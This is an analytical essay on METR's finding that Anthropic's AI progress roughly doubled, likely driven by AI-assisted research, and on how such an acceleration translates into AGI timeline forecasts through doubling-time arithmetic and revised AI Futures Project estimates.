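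Forecasters outside the company therefore have to judge how far to trust the sources as well as the evidence. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might have liked to hear that its progress had doubled. But its public report in August had made its progress seem slower than METR thought the private data justified, which we wouldn't expect from a company trying to exaggerate.

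Someone who trusts METR's judgement completely should use a figure near 2, while someone who gives the hidden evidence no weight should probably use one between Ord's 1.4 and METR's 1.9. Both would conclude that the rate had risen.

### Why progress sped up

The cause matters because it affects how long a faster rate is likely to last. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Anthropic used more compute than before, but its use had been growing all along, and that growth hadn't sped up enough to explain the change.

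METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as possible causes. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster growth began. But according to Rodriguez, those causes can't easily explain why the faster growth continued. METR's best guess is that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it stresses how uncertain this number is.

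Part of the case is that progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The share of research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, then rose from almost nothing early in the year to about a quarter in August. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that its independent work would soon matter more.

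Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. If the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain for each person had produced only about a twofold gain in progress.

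METR's 80% figure helps explain how Anthropic could report no sustained doubling due to AI six weeks before METR reported progress at around twice the old rate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than a doubling. The two findings are closer than they look, since METR's rate also includes speedup from other causes.

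### A slow baseline and easy tests

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. If those two years were slow for Anthropic, one good year could match them without being extraordinary.

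Epoch AI's index suggests that Anthropic improved more slowly than the industry during METR's baseline period. Early in that period, in March 2024, Anthropic had the best score in the index with Claude 3 Opus. It took the lead again in June, lost it to OpenAI in September, and didn't clearly regain it for nearly two years. A company that starts a period in first place and ends it behind must have improved more slowly than the leaders, so some of Anthropic's later speed could have come from catching up. For example, if Anthropic had been improving at 80% of the leaders' pace (an invented figure), 1.9 times its old rate would be only about 1.5 times theirs.

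The index as a whole shows no doubling among released models. Between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose by about 20 points a year. No model clearly beat GPT-5.5 Pro until September, so the rate from October 2025 to the end of August 2026 was only about 12 points a year. These figures depend heavily on where each period ends, but together they look like a steady pace with the usual unevenness.

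A steady public trend doesn't refute METR's estimate, because it leaves out the unreleased models that raised that estimate. But it does limit what a forecaster can infer about the industry. If Anthropic had been level with its rivals when it doubled its pace, it should now be far ahead of them, unless they had sped up too. Anthropic's acceleration looked smaller when METR compared the company with its rivals instead of with its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than other companies had. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

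Another weakness is that the AECI measures performance on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR doesn't know whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. If it hasn't, the finding is more useful for forecasting AI research, where many tasks have clear scores, than for the café in Stockholm.

But METR could also have underestimated the change. Some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a single average for the year would hide. Continued automation of research might speed up progress again. AECI scores have also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, AI's benchmark scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

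### The threshold and the models to come

METR also commented on the August risk report on the day it published its assessment. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, writing about her METR colleagues' assessment, said the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

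Anthropic made its own determination five days later, in a filing for its share sale. It wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

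The filing shouldn't count as another early advance. Anthropic knows more about its next models than outsiders do, so its expectation is evidence. But that expectation rests partly on the recent progress that METR measured, so a forecaster who updates fully on both the filing and METR's measurements will count some of that progress twice.

New models should eventually show whether the lead keeps growing, but two of Anthropic's decisions will make those models harder to interpret. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it could improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones.

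Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and the delay stops all progress for six weeks. Over six months, it would gain nine months of progress at the old rate instead of twelve, so its measured rate would be 1.5 times the old one instead of twice. The true effect should be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. Still, a forecaster who concluded from the lower figure that Anthropic could no longer sustain the faster rate would be wrong, because the drop would come from its decision to slow down.

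The opposite mistake is possible when the delayed model arrives. If it is much larger than Mythos, it may bring another jump, and its first score will again fit either a one-off jump or a faster rate. The smaller models that Anthropic trains before and after it will be more informative, because they show how quickly the company's models improve when size stays about the same.

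## How a faster rate becomes an earlier date

A forecaster who accepts that AI is improving faster still has to work out how much closer that brings the milestone. Time horizons grow by repeated doubling, so the simplest estimate is:

time remaining = doublings still needed × doubling time

Suppose the best models have a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, about the longest METR can reliably measure, and the milestone requires 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, that takes about 49 months. It takes about 28 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 20 months if it is 89 days, METR's January estimate for models since 2024.

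A one-off jump that doubles the horizon removes only one of the seven doublings, which brings the date forward by seven months at the slow rate or four at the fast one. Going from the slow rate to the fast one brings it forward by 21 months. Errors in the starting point shift the date in the same way as jumps. If the true horizon today is 8 or 32 hours instead of 16, the date is wrong by one doubling time.

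The 2,000 hours are only an illustration. An AI that completes half of all year-long software tasks might still be unable to run a research project, or AI might transform research well before it can complete half of those tasks.

### How far there is to go

The required horizon can matter as much as the rate. This table gives the wait in months, starting from 16 hours.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4 months each | At 89 days each |
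|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 | 28 | 20 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 60 | 34 | 25 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 72 | 41 | 30 |

At four months per doubling, the wait ranges from 14 to 41 months depending on the requirement. That range is about as wide as the 20 to 49 months that the three doubling times give for a working year. METR can measure the doubling time, but forecasters have to guess the requirement.

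Both numbers changed in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Its milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its results and several new models came out, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one.

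Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. We can roughly estimate what each change contributed by assuming that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about two and a half hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. In the simple formula, the shorter doubling time then brings the date forward by about 17 months and the lower requirement by another six. His median moved less than that total, perhaps because his full model already allowed later doublings to come faster.

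Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although he changed the doubling time less. His original forecast had a longer wait, so the same percentage cut removed more months.

Even after the update, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were two years apart. A difference of half a month per doubling explains only about five months of that gap over ten doublings. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project attributed much of the rest to intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt that progress was slower.

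By August, AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in this use of time horizons. It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group came to prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest version of this approach assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the gain doubled every five months. On those estimates, the gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

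With this measure, the requirement matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the full model, adds only about four months. The starting value matters much more. An uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April, would shorten the wait to 13 months, while 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, would lengthen it to 44 months.

The staff surveys also show how a one-off jump can inflate the estimated rate of progress. AI Futures Project reports that employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. But Mythos had arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other researchers he respected thought progress was slower. With a two-month doubling time, the 21-month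 wait would have been less than nine months.

### Rates measured over a few months

Anthropic's revenue is a more extreme example of how extrapolation can go wrong. Wiblin calculated that over five and a half months it had grown at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. It reached an annualised $47 billion in May 2026, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would equal the world's current annual output in early 2028. Wiblin doesn't forecast this, and he warns that the growth rate comes from a very short period.

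Turning a few months of growth into an annual rate magnifies every error. To annualise three months of growth, we raise the growth factor to the fourth power, so if the starting figure is 10% too low, the annual factor comes out about 50% too high. The extrapolation then applies that factor again for every further year.

Slower growth gives a much later date. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and at that pace it would equal world output in late 2029. In August, AI Futures Project expected growth to slow soon and used a median growth rate of five to seven times a year, which moves the date to between mid-2030 and early 2031. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. If it kept tripling every year, it would equal world output in late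 2033.

None of these dates is a sensible forecast of AGI. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, so even tripling is exceptional. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates the combined revenue of the leading AI companies to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but concedes that there is "something silly" about doing so, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The paper still gives the method some weight, since AI could in principle do every kind of work. But the growth rate is unstable, and it is unclear how much revenue would show that AGI had arrived.

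### When each doubling comes sooner

The simple formula assumes a constant doubling time, but many forecasters expect it to shrink. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt explains that an AI good enough at noticing and fixing its own mistakes can keep working, so beyond some point a longer task is hardly more difficult than a shorter one. Each doubling of the time horizon then becomes easier than the last. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of any length, its horizon will be infinite, which growth at a constant doubling time would never reach.

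Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 21 months, compared with 28 at a constant doubling time, and infinitely many take 40. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, seven take about 38 months.

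AI's contribution to AI research can affect q. Suppose that after each doubling, the next one requires k times as much research effort, because the easier ideas have already been found, while better AI multiplies the available effort by m. The next doubling takes k/m times as long, so q is k/m. If k is 1.5 and m is 1.67, q is about 0.9 and progress keeps accelerating. If m is only 1.36, q is about 1.1 and progress slows, even though AI is helping more each time. Forecasters who agree about today's rate can expect very different futures if they disagree slightly about the strength of this feedback.

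The AI Futures model has a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and describes that sensitivity as excessive. It proposes a model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't rely on time horizons in the same way. Having fewer parameters makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the remaining ones could still be wrong.

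A short record contains very little information about whether doublings are getting faster. If horizons have doubled four times in 16 months, each doubling may have taken four months, or each may have been 10% shorter than the last, falling from about 4.7 months to 3.4. If both paths begin and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about a fifth of a doubling, or 16% of the horizon. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers more than three doublings.

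Seven more doublings would take 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but 16 if it keeps shrinking. To have an 80% chance of telling the two paths apart, we would need about 125 models spread evenly over the 16 months, even if they scattered around the true path by only a quarter of a doubling.

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes a statistical detector for this kind of acceleration and reports that it works well on simulated data, but acknowledges that he hasn't validated it on suitable real data. His definition of accelerating growth as a positive third derivative is also a problem, because ordinary exponential growth has one.

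Greenblatt already sees doubling times shrinking on easily checked software tasks, which is some evidence that they could shrink on other tasks too. But an AI can find its own mistakes most easily on those software tasks, so doubling times for other work may not start to shrink until models are much more capable.

### The forecasts after METR's report

In November, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led AI Futures to make a much larger revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) treated METR's estimates as its most important new evidence, though a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the redacted report "is missing too much". The update's own calculation also put the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures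 model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up at least that large by November. This is evidently the 4% that Mowshowitz reported, so the result did fall beyond the 96th percentile.

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. As recently as April, Kokotajlo had expected the Automated Coder in mid-2028, so comparing only the dates understates how far his forecast moved. In August, he had still given the harder milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

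The authors compared several ways of getting from the faster rate to a date:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
- Extending staff estimates of uplift exponentially gave mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gave late 2027.
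- Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November gave February 2027.

The straight-line projection assumes no further acceleration, so an early date doesn't depend entirely on feedback. But the agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on many of the same reports about one company. The methods also measure different things, and someone has to guess how much research taste or uplift a Superhuman AI Researcher would have.

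The February date deserves the most caution. It comes from a small and extreme part of a model that had just made a bad prediction, for reasons that could not be established. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because using the November speed-up alone had selected futures in which AI's contribution was growing too fast.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He warns that small differences in acceleration can change the date greatly, as the shrinking doubling times above illustrate.

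When the milestone arrives also depends on what companies choose to do. Since August, AI Futures has forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as technically possible. Anthropic has already delayed its next large training run, so the milestone could arrive later than forecast even if AI Futures is right about the technology. A forecast of the actual date must add time for any slowdown.

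### Accepting the faster rate without moving far

A forecaster can accept all of METR's findings and still move a distant date only slightly, partly because computing power may grow more slowly from around 2030. Wiblin explains that the world's supply of computing power for AI triples every year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20%. AI companies have made up part of the difference by taking chips and memory that would otherwise go into phones, games and other computers, but by 2030 there will be much less left to take.

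Suppose horizons double every four months for three years and then every twelve months. A milestone seven doublings away still arrives in 28 months, before the slowdown, but one 15 doublings away takes nine years instead of the five it would have taken at the faster rate.

The usual reply is that AI will find more efficient methods, so progress will need fewer new chips. Companies could also spend more on each answer. Wiblin notes that AI costs about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks, so it could think about 30 times as long before the costs were equal. That would provide a one-off jump, probably a modest one for some tasks, because longer thinking eventually stops helping much. Neither guarantees the fast rate will last, but together they make 2030 a less certain endpoint than the chip supply alone suggests.

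AI performance may also improve more slowly on messy tasks. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that, of the tasks at its 50% horizon, a model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. On AA-Briefcase, a newer test that simulates a month of professional work with thousands of disorganised files, Claude Fable 5 fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

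How much this delays a milestone depends on whether the gap is constant or growing. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on a company's ordinary internal tasks were two to three times shorter than on METR's, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. A constant gap of that size delays a milestone by 1 to 1.6 doublings, or about four to six months at the fast rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

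If Naam is right, a forecaster who relies on METR's doubling time will expect the milestone much too soon. But at METR's faster rate, horizons would double only once in four months, so a single disappointing release, or a change in the tasks that employees gave to AI, could account for much of the difference. Another year of the same data would be far more useful.

The slow improvement in judgment that Greenblatt noticed may be holding back messy work. Outside the areas where companies do a lot of reinforcement learning, he attributed most of that improvement to pretraining, which he thought was progressing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. But by August, AI Futures Project had seen preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. Those tasks had answers that could be checked, so they left out many of the decisions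 Greenblatt was worried about.

The milestone may require much more than programming. Wiblin says nobody knows which human skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It might need insights like those of the best researchers, or it might manage with mediocre insight and an enormous number of fast workers. It might also need to learn from far fewer examples than current models do. Kokotajlo was generally unimpressed by claims that AI had reached a fundamental limit, because AI had overcome so many supposed limits in the past decade. But he too considered data efficiency and learning on the job plausible exceptions.

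Definitions explain part of the gap between the AI Futures forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, AI counted as AGI only if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, so their overall median would be later. The survey came before METR's November report, but a research speed-up at one company wouldn't necessarily bring AI much closer to mastering every occupation.

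Experiments may limit research even after AI can do all the work of researchers. In a simple model, a share f of research time goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, while everything else becomes s times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of research if f is one half, or make it ten times as fast if f is a tenth. Wiblin considers anything from a doubling to a 20-fold increase plausible, which in this model means that experiments take up between half and a twentieth of the time.

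Problems also get harder as a field advances. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a machine-learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but AI progress did not become hundreds of times faster. Better tools may have mostly kept progress at its old pace as research became more difficult.

Forecasters who expect a larger speed-up reply that better researchers also choose better experiments. The AI Futures model therefore treats research taste separately from programming. Once experiments are scarce, faster programming adds little, but better taste lets researchers learn more from each experiment. Lifland adds that companies with huge amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or sharp decline in returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's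 analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR tested this. A limit on experiments would also delay full automation less than it would delay what comes afterward.

Ord treats all this disagreement as evidence for broad timelines. Well-informed people have disagreed about AGI dates for years, and many of them give wide ranges. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that most of these people are wrong, usually without being an expert in all the fields their arguments draw on. Ord thinks we should prepare for both early and late arrivals, and he doesn't conclude that AGI is far away.

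Ord's timeline is broad, with a median about 12 years away and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Suppose progress doubles its pace for three years and then returns to the old rate, so that those three years deliver six years of progress. The early end of the interval moves from 3 years to 18 months, the median from 12 years to 9, and the late end from 100 years to 97. If progress during those three years is only 1.4 times as fast, which is Ord's estimate for Anthropic after removing the jump, the median moves closer by just over a year.

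The chance of a very early arrival changes more noticeably. If progress runs at double speed for three years, the chance of arrival within those three years equals the previous chance of arrival within six. Ord had put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, so the three-year chance would rise from 10% to a little over 20%, but there would still be an even chance of waiting more than nine years.
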